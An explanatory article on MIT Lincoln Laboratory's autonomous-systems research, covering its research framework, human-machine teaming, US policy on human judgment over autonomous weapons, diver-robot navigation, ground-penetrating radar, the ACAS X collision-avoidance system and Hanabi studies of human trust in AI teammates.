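# MIT Lincoln Laboratory's research on autonomous systems and human–machine teaming

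## The laboratory, its autonomy program and the place it gives to people

MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a defense research center in Lexington, Massachusetts, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the US government. As a federally funded research and development center, it advises the government and builds prototypes but leaves mass production to industry. The laboratory was founded in 1951, and its first job was air defense. Part of its work today is on autonomous systems, which are machines that sense, decide and act toward a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction. Its engineers build and test such machines for use under water, on the ground and in the air, and study how people work alongside them. Much of the laboratory's work is not public, so outsiders can judge only what the government has cleared for release.

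Several of the laboratory's publications on autonomy and AI list the same Air Force contract number. *Strategic Development Framework for Autonomous Systems Research & Development* (Singh, 2024), a set of slides on the research program, credits the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering under that contract. *Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez, Malyska and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by the laboratory director's office, credits the Air Force under the same contract. The Navy has also paid for some of the robotics.

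Several groups share the autonomy work. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Organization of Technical Groups* (2025) lists undersea systems under the air, missile and maritime defense division, AI technology under the cyber security division, and control and autonomous systems under engineering. The laboratory's website also includes a Tactical Autonomy Group, which is not on the May 2025 chart. According to the *Tactical Autonomy* page, this group designs, builds and field-tests software that robots use to perceive, decide and move, then hands it over to military and intelligence users.

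Building prototypes lets MIT Lincoln Laboratory influence a system's design early. What an operator's screen shows, or when a robot stops to ask, is easier to change in a prototype than in a finished product. The laboratory's *Embedded and AI Systems* page describes work with sponsors and industry at this stage. But a prototype project typically yields only a few dozen runs on a test field or an experiment with volunteers, rather than the years of service records that an airline has for its whole fleet.

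### Two projects from 2017

The laboratory devoted a 2017 issue of its journal to autonomous systems. Two projects described in its news pages give people nearly opposite roles.

One program, in collaborative robotics, began in February 2014 with money from the Office of Naval Research. *From Tools to Teammates* (2017) describes the researchers' imagined scenario, in which six Marines raid a compound. A robot with an infrared sensor scans for unexpected heat while small drones map the buildings in three dimensions. A display then overlays the inside of a hut on a Marine's view, drawn from where he stands, so that he seems to see through the wall.

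The team rehearsed this indoors. Cameras tracked people and objects to within a millimeter, projectors displayed a simulated compound on three walls, and a small wheeled research robot stood in for a future combat robot. The team gave much thought to how to communicate with a busy soldier, since a runner may not feel a vibrating vest and an earbud is little use in a noisy place. By 2017 the team had an infrared depth sensor and heat-colored maps, but a robot "teammate" was still a goal. The team had not yet measured whether any of this helped, and it left comparing people's performance with and without the robots' information to future work.

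The other project, in the same issue, automated the work of the analyst who, in an ordinary drone search, looks through the data from each pass and picks the next route. The laboratory wanted a small drone to find a radio transmitter without that help, and divided the search into two stages. The drone first flew a random pattern of many short hops and a few long ones, much as a foraging animal covers ground. Once it had three points with a strong enough signal, it treated them as a triangle, flipped the weakest corner across the line between the other two, flew to the new spot and measured again. If the signal there was the strongest yet, it went farther in the same direction; if the signal was weak, it came halfway back. The team flew 20 fully autonomous tests at a height of about 25 meters, inside a circle with a radius of 90 meters. The area was small and the conditions were favorable,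 and the researchers aimed only to give people a good starting point for a closer search.

### The research framework

Singh, an engineer in the control and autonomous systems group, organizes the program around the observe–orient–decide–act loop, which she adapts from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The search drone, for example, observes when it measures the radio signal, orients when it ranks its three points, decides when it picks a fourth, and acts when it flies there to measure again.

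Singh names four technical pillars. The first three, sensing and perception, planning and decision-making, and execution and control, follow the loop fairly closely. The fourth is coordination, collaboration and reorganization. It covers dividing up tasks, predicting what a partner intends and regrouping after a loss, none of which a single machine needs to do. Her subject is decision-making for "systems in motion", which includes drones and robot submarines but not programs that only answer questions.

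Three thrusts run across the pillars. Expeditionary autonomy is for hostile and uncertain places, and its hardware must be small, light and low-power. Assured autonomy is about establishing that a system can be relied on, including verification (checking that the system meets its specification), validation (checking that the specified behavior is what people want) and "behavioral bounding" (limiting what the system can do). The third thrust, novel mission areas, is about identifying where autonomy would be useful and which vehicles and sensors would suit the job.

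The stated objective of the whole program is to let a machine or a team run the loop "with reduced human intervention". Under expeditionary autonomy, Singh goes further, to "minimal human control", while under assured autonomy she asks for "trust-enabling" tests. These aims can conflict, because a person who confirms a waypoint or checks a camera feed has a chance to catch a mistake. Without those checks, mistakes have to be caught in testing beforehand. But testers can only try conditions they have thought of, and Singh wants machines for unpredictable and unstructured settings, where results from a test range are the least reliable guide.

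Her list for assured autonomy contains a similar difficulty. It includes both behavioral bounding and "learning how to learn", but a system that keeps learning after it passes a test is to some extent different from the one that was tested.

The aims can still be compatible. If engineers can prove that a robot submarine will never go below a set depth, its operators can leave it alone for hours without worrying that it will dive too deep. The aims conflict when nobody knows how to bound a behavior in advance, and Singh does not say which should take priority in that case.

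### Teaming, trust and who decides

In human–machine teaming, people and autonomous systems share a task and adjust to each other. Martinez and colleagues reserve the term for interdependent work. If the machine finishes its part and only passes the result along, they call it collaboration, which is a broader term. They also classify arrangements by how closely the person is involved in decisions. A person in the loop works jointly with the machine, a person on the loop supervises it, and a person out of the loop takes no part in normal operation. People were out of the loop during one of those 20 test flights.

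Martinez and colleagues cite research that found that making a machine more autonomous requires more attention to the people around it. They still have to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and be able to redirect it, and all of this gets harder as the machine does more by itself. The laboratory has since worked on this problem with divers and an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV, an untethered robot submarine that steers itself), with AI partners in the card game Hanabi, and with people checking a robot's written requirements.

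Such teams depend on calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do. Suppose a Marine walks into a room that the see-through-walls display shows as empty, but the drone mapped it five minutes ago and someone has entered since. He has trusted the display too much. The 2017 team anticipated this problem and planned time tags to help users judge how old a map was. A squad can also trust the display too little. If the map is current and correct but the squad doubts it and sends two people to look through the window, in view of a sniper, it puts them at needless risk.

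The 2019 study divides decisions by the consequence of a wrong answer and the confidence people can place in the machine. The machine can decide when the consequence is low and the confidence is high, but a person should decide when lives are at stake.

If the search drone's software were right 98 times in 100, a figure invented for illustration, it would make about 20 mistakes in a thousand choices. When the software chooses where to fly next, each mistake is a wasted hop that the next radio reading reveals, so the drone can make that decision itself. If the drone instead used a camera to pick out vehicles for attack, the same error rate would mean about 20 wrong vehicles with people inside, and no later reading could put that right. The drone may therefore suggest a vehicle, but a person decides whether to attack it.

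This rule is sensible but rough. Its weakness is that it relies on an estimate of confidence, and a badly calibrated estimate assigns decisions to the wrong party. Martinez and colleagues warn that lives are at stake when an AI system recommends the wrong course with high confidence. They also don't present the division as permanent. Writing in January 2019, they expected people to keep high-consequence decisions "in the near future" and authority to pass back and forth between person and machine as circumstances change.

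### What US policy asks of people

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) quote the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

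A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not ban any particular weapon. It requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before fielding, though Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it allows this review to be waived and leaves key terms ambiguous. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a mapping robot or a search drone like the ones from 2017.

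Dozens of countries have shown interest in a treaty based on a different phrase, "meaningful human control". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, but they seem to require a person's involvement at different stages. A commander might study the shipping in a stretch of sea, find only warships, and send a weapon to circle there for an hour and attack what it finds. She would have exercised judgment, arguably enough for the American wording. If the radio link then failed and a fishing boat sailed in, nobody could call the weapon off, and it would be hard to say that anybody had control.

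The distinction between human judgement and human control has recently become less clear. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Britain wants meaningful control through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. Hepworth and colleagues would drop control as the standard because they think it assumes that a person manages each machine closely, whereas a commander with many capable machines states an intent and delegates.

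Combat experience doesn't settle the matter either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion. He authorized fire, which went to the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, at least in close ground combat, though he allows that autonomous weapons may work in emptier settings such as the open ocean. But human judgment failed in his story, and he grants that software that flags contradictions might have helped. The story is better evidence that people need help with judgment, and that a person should answer for the result, than that people are reliable.

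The 2023 text stayed in place through 2025. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still called the update pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. The memorandum stresses the chain of command and calls for systems that people can monitor and correct, which is closer to the language of control. It never uses the phrase "human judgment".

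Congress may push in the same direction. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on a proposal to clarify the vague standard. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, step in or shut it down, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. But in October 2026, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* covered a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

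Lincoln Laboratory works for the department that sets this policy, and if the laboratory helps to design a weapon, the directive becomes a design requirement. The laboratory's 2019 study says that the decision to act rests with "well-trained humans in the loop", but this is a general remark about national security. Neither the study's chapter on teaming nor Singh's slides discuss judgment over the use of force separately. The closest example in the chapter is a decision to deploy troops.

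## How its vehicles navigate, perceive and avoid collisions

Before an autonomous vehicle can plan a route, it has to work out where it is and what surrounds it, the first of Singh's four pillars. The difficulties vary by setting. GPS signals barely penetrate seawater, a flooded dirt road has no lane markings, and two aircraft flying toward each other may have less than a minute to avoid a collision.

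### Under water: a diver and a robot submarine

If an undersea cable breaks and an island loses power, a ship can haul up the whole line, or its crew can steer remotely operated vehicles along it. *Human-machine teaming dives underwater*, an MIT Mechanical Engineering article that MIT Lincoln Laboratory posted on March 30, 2026, describes another option, in which an autonomous underwater vehicle maps the line and locates the fault, and a diver repairs it. Madeline Miller leads the project, which the Laboratory's *Projects* page lists as "Underwater PB&J".

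The diver contributes dexterity and skill at recognizing objects, and the vehicle contributes speed, endurance and computing. Divers navigate poorly because they may have only a compass and a count of their fin kicks. Miller also wants the pair to work where nobody has surveyed the bottom, such as a foreign harbor for which the team has only a satellite picture.

The vehicle locates the diver by sound. Its acoustic modem sends a ping, and the diver's modem replies after a fixed delay. The vehicle subtracts that delay from the total time and halves the remainder to get the one-way travel time. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 meters per second, so a one-way time of 0.2 seconds means the diver is 300 meters away. *The WHOI Micro-Modem* (Freitag, Grund and colleagues, 2014) describes a modem from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution that times a ping to about 125 microseconds,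 in which sound travels less than 20 centimeters.

But a distance measurement gives no direction, so it places the diver somewhere on a sphere around the vehicle. A depth reading narrows this to a circle. A second ping from another spot gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points. By then the diver and vehicle have both moved, so the software also needs to know how they moved. *Cooperative Localization in Anchor-Free Environments for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Flynn, Hart and Leonard, 2022) lists the basic ingredients as an estimated position, a heading and speed from sensors, and the measured distance between the teammates.

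The software looks for the two paths that best fit all of this at once. In simplified form, it chooses the diver's positions *d*, the vehicle's positions *v* and the current *c* to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_k \frac{(r_k-\lVert d_k-v_k\rVert)^2}{\sigma_r^2}+\sum_k \frac{\lVert d_{k+1}-d_k-(u_k+c)\,\Delta t\rVert^2}{\sigma_d^2}+\text{a similar term for the vehicle's motion}$$

Here *r* is the measured distance at time step *k*, *u* is the diver's velocity through the water, and Δ*t* is the time between steps. The first term penalizes paths that don't match the pings, and the second penalizes those that don't match the diver's compass and swimming speed. Each σ is the typical error in a measurement, so noisy measurements count for less.

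If a diver swims north at half a meter per second toward a target 400 meters away, while a current carries her east at a quarter of a meter per second, her compass and kick count will put her on the target after 800 seconds, but she will be 200 meters east of it. The error is detectable because the distances measured from the pings change in a way that swimming north can't explain, and the current accounts for the difference in the best fit.

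John Leonard's marine robotics group at MIT tried the method with two kayaks, one standing in for the diver and the other for a REMUS 100, a small commercial AUV. The average error at the end of a 400-meter trip was 4.53 meters, or just over 1 percent of the distance, according to *AUV-Assisted Diver Navigation* (2022). But that figure comes from people paddling on calm water. The method needed no beacons on the seabed, no visual contact and no prior data on currents. For a thesis on the same experiments, *Human-Autonomy Teaming for Improved Diver Navigation*, Pelletier used a solver that updates the estimate during the trip, so the diver can correct course before the end.

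#### What the currents changed

Miller's team put the algorithms on a type of AUV the US Navy routinely uses and took it to sea. She says the "optimization problem blows up quickly" when ocean forces push everything around.

One reason is the number of unknowns. A steady current adds only two for the whole trip, its speed and its direction, and a few dozen pings can determine both. If the push on the diver changes between pings, each interval adds two more unknowns, one for each horizontal direction, but each ping supplies only one number. Many paths then fit the data about equally well, including some far from the real one.

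The team responded by putting more sensors on the diver. In the later tests, each diver carried a tube-shaped prototype tablet, the "tube-let", with a pressure and depth sensor, a ranging modem and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. In principle, the inertial unit complements the pings. The pings are too infrequent to track each surge that pushes the diver sideways, but an accelerometer can detect these surges. It can't detect a steady drift, which a series of pings reveals.

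O'Neill (2023) worked on the same weakness in a doctoral thesis that Leonard advised. He added measured currents and had the software update its model of each diver's movement, because divers swim at quite different paces. The trips became more efficient, with fewer changes of heading, and the position error stayed within a few meters, although surface craft again stood in for both partners.

The vehicle's estimate of its own position can also be wrong. If that estimate is ten meters too far north, the diver's estimated position will be about ten meters too far north as well, even if the measured distances are perfect. Flynn and colleagues ask how to handle this uncertainty and what path the vehicle should take around the diver. The path matters because a vehicle that stays on one side measures along nearly the same line each time, and the diver could drift some way across that line with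 hardly any change in distance. Moving around the diver makes the distance circles cross at wider angles, but the vehicle has to travel farther.

#### A classifier that asks the diver

The vehicle also has to recognize what it finds. Cameras fail in dark or murky water. Sonar works there, but its images show only shapes and shadows. Researchers have few large collections of labeled sonar images for training a program, and objects in the sea may be hard to recognize because they are overgrown or broken, such as a tire covered in mussels or a crashed aircraft in pieces.

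Miller's team is developing a program that classifies objects during the mission using both camera and sonar data. When its confidence is low, it is supposed to send the diver a box around part of an image with its best guess, such as a tire. The diver can confirm the guess or point to another part of the image.

The acoustic link severely limits this exchange. Freitag and colleagues report that their modem sends 80 bits per second by default and up to 5,000 in its fast mode. Miller's team uses a commercial modem, which may differ, but these rates indicate the scale. By comparison, an uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel color image at 24 bits per pixel contains about 7.4 million bits.

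| Message | Size in bits | Time at 80 bits per second | Time at 5,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full color image, 640 × 480 pixels | 7,372,800 | about 26 hours | about 25 minutes |
| Gray thumbnail, 64 × 64 pixels | 32,768 | about 7 minutes | about 7 seconds |
| Label, confidence and box corners | 80 | 1 second | a fraction of a second |

These times leave out pauses and lost packets. The 25 minutes for a full image agrees with the article's estimate of "tens of minutes", which is a long time for someone breathing from a tank. The fast mode also requires the diver to carry an extra processor board to receive the data. Data transmissions on this modem generally drown out navigation pings, so if the vehicle sent the full image without pausing to measure distance, the quarter-meter-per-second current from the earlier example would carry the diver about 370 meters before the transmission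 ended.

So the team is looking for the smallest message that is still useful. The label and box require little data, but they give the diver almost no way to judge the guess unless she can see the object herself. A thumbnail gives her some evidence, though compression may remove the detail that distinguishes a mine from a tire. Her reply is easy to send because a yes or no fits into the modem's shortest packet, which holds 21 bits.

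High-confidence errors, which Martinez and colleagues warn about, are a harder problem. If the classifier labels a mussel-covered mine as a rock with high confidence, the diver never receives a question about it.

Caroline Keenan, a doctoral student who works with both Miller's and Leonard's groups, is studying whether camera classifiers can be used to train sonar classifiers. For example, if both sensors view the same object in clear water, the camera classifier's output could label the sonar image, so people would have much less labeling to do. The sonar classifier would also learn the camera classifier's mistakes.

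#### From boats to divers

After the kayak tests, Miller's team tested its AUV with larger boats standing in for the diver. Off Portsmouth, New Hampshire, the team used two University of New Hampshire research vessels, which could reach realistic ocean conditions but did not move much like a swimmer. On the Charles River in Boston, it used a small skiff that could match a diver's slow pace.

Human divers joined the tests in the summer of 2025, at Michigan Technological University's Great Lakes Research Center. MIT News' *Featured video* places that season's tests in the Atlantic, the Charles River and Lake Superior, and says they came at the end of the program. The divers swam with the tube-let but could not send answers back to it, so the team could not test the full exchange of question and reply. Diver and vehicle did not yet coordinate their movements either. The surface team could not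 talk to the divers underwater, so it had to plan the positions of diver and vehicle in advance to avoid a collision.

The article doesn't give the position error for the ocean tests or the divers, or the accuracy of the classifier. The 4.53-meter error from the kayak tests therefore doesn't establish how well the finished system performs. MIT Mechanical Engineering reported in 2026 that the laboratory's internal funding was ending and that Miller was looking for outside sponsors.

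### On the ground: buried landmarks and wet grass

A self-driving car usually finds its lane with cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and GPS. Snow can hide the road from cameras and lidar, and tall buildings or jamming can block GPS. Lincoln Laboratory's engineers found landmarks under the road, where weather doesn't cover them.

The Laboratory's localizing ground-penetrating radar sits beneath the vehicle and sends low-frequency radio pulses into the ground. Soil layers, rocks, roots and pipes reflect them in a pattern that differs from place to place. On a first drive, the system records these patterns with their GPS positions. On later drives, it compares each new scan with the stored map, trying small shifts in position and heading to find the best match. In *Localizing Ground Penetrating RADAR*, Cornick, Koechling and colleagues (2016) ran this comparison 126 times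 a second on a highway. At speeds of up to 100 kilometers an hour, the typical sideways error was 4.3 centimeters, in a lane more than three meters wide.

The method fails where nobody has driven with the radar before, or where road crews have since dug up the ground. When Ort, Gilitschenski and Rus (2020) tested the radar at MIT in different weather, snow made little difference, but rain did more harm because wet soil reflects radio waves differently from the dry soil recorded in the map.

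The technology began with the military task of finding buried explosives. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Advanced Capabilities and Systems* page shows a Husky mine-detection vehicle that went to Afghanistan so the military could evaluate how well its radar found them. The laboratory says the radar first helped troops navigate there in 2013. WaveSense, a company later renamed GPR, then took the localization method to the car industry.

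The laboratory's newer ground work involves robots that drive off-road through unfamiliar terrain, where a stored map is little help. One project, Autonomous Mobility Through Intelligent Collaboration, pairs ground vehicles with aircraft for off-road military missions. An aircraft can look behind a ridge or into a ditch before the ground vehicle reaches it. The project's plans include collecting data during soldiers' training exercises, but its public descriptions contain no results, so it is unclear how much the aircraft help.

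More is public about HYPE2GO, which concerns what the ground is made of. A color camera records three broad bands of light, from which a program can learn to label an area as grass or road. *Field Calibration of Hyperspectral Cameras for Terrain Inference* (2025) points out that such labels miss differences that affect a wheeled vehicle, such as ice on soil, oil on a road and waterlogged grass. A hyperspectral camera records many narrow bands, and because materials reflect each band differently, software can infer moisture, surface composition or plant health.

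MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *HYPE2GO* page describes a sensing platform that combines such a camera with lidar and inertial sensors. The team collected data over varied terrain and in varied light, then trained models, with little hand labeling, to turn the data into a cost map. A cost map divides the ground into cells and scores each cell by how hard or risky it is to cross, so a planner can add up the scores along each route and choose the one with the lowest total.

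Suppose a robot's route planner assigns a penalty of 2 to each cell of dry grass or gravel and 8 to each cell of waterlogged grass. A straight route over ten waterlogged cells totals 80, while a detour over 25 gravel cells totals 50, so the robot takes the detour. If the waterlogged cells are classified from the camera image only as "grass", the straight route totals 20, and the robot drives onto the waterlogged ground.

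The team hopes that richer data will allow smaller models whose decisions are easier to interpret. This is plausible because a model that receives a direct sign of moisture has less to infer from color and texture. However, the laboratory's page includes no comparison with an ordinary camera. Light reflected from the surface also can't show how deep a puddle is, and the light that reaches the camera depends on the sun and clouds as well as the soil, so calibration in the field matters. The researchers want sharper images and coverage of the shortwave infrared, where water absorbs strongly. A robot that steers itself by these maps as it drives is still a goal.

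### In the air: a table of answers worked out in advance

Lincoln Laboratory has worked on collision avoidance since the 1970s, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) brought it in to help develop TCAS, the system on today's airliners. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. It is a rule-based agent, and its rules grew complicated as engineers amended them over the decades.

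For its successor, ACAS X, engineers specify how aircraft tend to move and which outcomes are bad, and a computer works out the best response. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), published in the laboratory's journal, treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices with uncertain results. In the version for airliners, the state includes the difference in altitude, each aircraft's rate of climb or descent, the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally, and the advice already in force. The possible actions are to give no advice or to advise a particular climb or descent.

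Nobody knows what the other aircraft will do next, or how quickly the pilot will respond, so the model assigns probabilities to the possible next states. It also assigns a very high cost to a near-collision and small costs to alerts and reversals of advice. The expected cost *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s* is then

$$Q(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where *C* is the immediate cost and *P* is the probability of reaching the next state *s′*. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is known, and works backward one step at a time. It stores the results in a table.

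An example with invented numbers shows how the table determines when the system alerts the pilot. Thirty seconds before closest approach, staying silent might have an expected penalty of 3 and a climb advisory a penalty of 6, mostly because the advisory would disturb a pilot who is probably in no danger. The system stays silent because it can still alert later. At twenty seconds, with the other aircraft still approaching, the penalty is 12 for silence and 7 for the advisory, so the system tells the pilot to climb.

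In flight, the sensors leave some doubt about the true state, so the system considers several possible states and weights each by its probability. It then looks up the cost of each action in those states and chooses the action with the lowest average cost. This is quick because the hard computation is already done, and engineers can inspect the answers before any flight. The answers are only as good as the assumptions used to compute them, though. If real drones turn more sharply than the modeled ones, the actions in the table may not be the best ones.

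#### The version for uncrewed aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, and it may climb too slowly to escape vertically. ACAS Xu, the version for larger uncrewed aircraft, can therefore advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and can use radar to track aircraft that have no transponder. Underhill's *A Future of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* describes the laboratory's Surveillance Systems group, which works on such "detect and avoid" systems as well as collision avoidance for other aircraft.

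Turns make the table much larger. If seven quantities describe an encounter and each can take 20 values, the table needs 1.28 billion entries for each possible action. Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to imitate an early ACAS Xu table, which cut the storage by a factor of about a thousand. But engineers could no longer read the answers from a table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) responded with Reluplex, a method for proving what a network will do across a range of inputs. They proved that many of the prototype networks met particular safety requirements, and found inputs for which some did not.

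Most testing of ACAS X takes place in simulation, because real near-collisions are rare and dangerous to stage. Lincoln Laboratory built statistical models of encounters from radar recordings and used the models to generate many artificial encounters. In such simulations, the airliner version led to a lower risk of collision than TCAS and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. In late 2014, NASA, the FAA and industry partners also flight-tested an early ACAS Xu on Ikhana, NASA's version of the Predator B drone, in encounters with crewed aircraft.

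RTCA, which writes technical standards for American aviation, published the standard for ACAS Xu in 2020 and one for a small-drone version in 2022. Manufacturers can seek approval for equipment that meets these standards, but they don't require operators to install it, whereas TCAS is mandatory on large airliners.

While there is time, the remote pilot decides how to avoid other aircraft. The system shows which headings and altitudes would keep the aircraft well clear, and the pilot chooses among them and talks to air traffic control. In the last seconds before a possible collision, the aircraft can maneuver by itself, because the radio link may lag or fail, but the pilot can override the maneuver.

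Pilots' ability to override TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, is valuable when the system is wrong but dangerous when it is right. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner received a TCAS instruction to climb while a controller was telling them to descend. They followed the controller. The crew of an approaching cargo jet followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

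## Experiments on whether people trust an AI teammate

Lincoln Laboratory researchers have used a card game to study teamwork in which a person must repeatedly guess a partner's intentions and act on those guesses. This is closer teamwork than a pilot has with a collision-avoidance system, which gives a single instruction that the pilot either follows or doesn't.

### Hanabi and the agents that play it

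In Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per color, each running from 1 to 5. A perfect game scores 25. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all of the partner's cards of one color or number. A third wrong play ends the game.

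Players are not allowed to communicate in any other way. This makes the game useful for research, because people can judge a partner only by its moves and the score, not by its voice, looks or small talk.

Good players also read more into a hint than its literal content. If your partner points to a single card and tells you it is red, you may guess that she wants you to play it, since she is unlikely to waste a hint. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) analyzed 425 games from an online platform. They calculated that 31.4 percent of plays should fail if people used only literal information, but 5.3 percent actually failed. Players on that platform share a published set of conventions, so casual players probably infer less.

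A learned agent develops its strategy through reinforcement learning. It plays without being told which moves are right, receives a reward (here, the points scored), and adjusts itself so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. This takes far more games than any person would play, so the agent usually practices with a copy of itself, which is called self-play.

Two copies of an agent that train together can develop a private code. They might use a red hint to mean "discard your oldest card", while a separately trained pair uses a blue hint for the same thing. Researchers test for this problem with cross-play, in which an agent plays with partners it didn't train with. One learned agent, SAD, averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 3.0 in cross-play.

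*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a remedy, a training method that shuffles the names of the colors so that agents gain nothing from a code that depends on a specific color, such as red. The resulting agent, also called Other-Play, averaged 22.5 in cross-play and 15.8 in a small test with people. But some Other-Play agents still use a hint of any color to mean "discard your fifth card", because shuffling the names doesn't remove a code that works with every color.

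Other-Play also assumes that the partner has trained the same way. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) paired agents from 11 differently programmed versions of Other-Play in another game. The agents cooperated about as well across versions as within one, but people haven't had that training.

### The 2021 study

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues compared Other-Play, a learned agent, with SmartBot, a rule-based agent. The laboratory had built neither. Other-Play had the best published cross-play score, and SmartBot had the best self-play score of any rule-based agent. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more.

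Twenty-nine adults played three games with each of the two agents. The order varied, and the study was single-blind, so the players didn't know which agent they had. They answered questions after every game and compared the agents at the end.

The scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.709). If the agents were equal, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 71 percent of the time. That doesn't prove they were equal, since Hanabi scores vary widely with the deck and the player, and 29 people played only 174 games.

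The players' opinions were much clearer. In the final comparison, they favored SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood. The exception was mental workload, but some players said Other-Play took little effort because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Some participants preferred the agent they had scored lower with. One scored 70 of a possible 75 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, then chose the strongest available preference for SmartBot.

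The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced gave Other-Play lower marks for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the ten novices did. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognizing familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this skill useless. They add that experience correlated significantly with higher scores for SmartBot but not for Other-Play, though correlations of 0.25 and 0.19 are weak support for their explanation.

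MIT Lincoln Laboratory announced that "all 29 participants" had reported a clear preference for SmartBot, the rule-based agent, but the paper's main results don't include that count. The researchers tested whether the group's average answer differed from neutral, and that average could clearly favor SmartBot even if several people preferred Other-Play. Unanimity would also be surprising because the novices rated the two agents similarly after individual games.

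The experiment was part of the laboratory's Mission-Ready Reinforcement Learning project (MeRLin), whose researchers wanted to find out what keeps collaborative AI from moving beyond games into practical use. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, thought that if the agent could explain its strange moves, players might come to trust it even though its decisions hadn't changed. That would help the participant with 70 points, who had trusted Other-Play too little. But a persuasive explanation could also lead someone whose games with the agent had gone badly to trust it more than it deserved.

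### Any-Play and its untested assumption

In 2022 Allen and Keane Lucas, a former intern at the laboratory, instead changed how the agent was trained. Their method, Any-Play, gives the agent's training partner a hidden label that stands for a style of play. The partner has to play in a recognizably different way for each label, so the agent practices with many kinds of partner. The agent has to score points and also work out the label from the partner's moves.

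The researchers paired the new agent with more than 100 Hanabi agents produced by other algorithms. It did better with these unfamiliar partners than the other agents compared did with theirs. This test, called inter-algorithm cross-play, is harder than ordinary cross-play because the partners were trained by different methods. Allen considered it the most realistic test when people aren't available.

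MIT Lincoln Laboratory had not yet tested Any-Play with people, and it acknowledged that the link between such scores and human preference was still a hypothesis. If the scores did predict people's opinions, they could be used in place of human feedback during training, since people can't sit through millions of games saying what they dislike.

### The 2025 study

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis with 241 people and eight agents for *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. The agents were SmartBot, Other-Play, Any-Play, the rule-based HolmesBot, RandomBot (which picks any legal move), and three versions of an agent trained by off-belief learning.

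Off-belief learning prevents private codes in a different way. At level 1, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so it relies almost entirely on what a hint literally reveals. At each higher level, the agent assumes its partner plays at the level below. The study used levels 1, 2 and 4.

Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers dropped the first game of each set as practice. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score. Afterward they rated each agent's teamwork, predictability and trustworthiness, how well each side understood the other, and how well the team would do in the future. The researchers added up these six answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

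People rated the off-belief agents among the best, so the 2021 result can't be explained simply by a preference for rule-based agents over learned ones. They rated Any-Play and Other-Play low, although these two had the best scores with unfamiliar AI agents, at 16.1 and 16.4 points, compared with 12.5 to 14.8 for the three off-belief agents.

Players rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly in 2025. Siu and colleagues describe this as largely in line with their earlier work, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong preference for SmartBot in 2021. The mix of players may explain the difference. Most of the 2021 group considered themselves experienced, while only 93 of the 241 players in 2025 rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or higher, and novices in 2021 had also rated the two agents similarly.

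The researchers then correlated the teamwork rating with measures of each agent's behavior. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. They calculated each correlation with and without RandomBot, which is so bad that it can create a trend by itself.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating, all eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the games with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
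| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with AI agents from other algorithms | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How well one player's move predicts the other's next move (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
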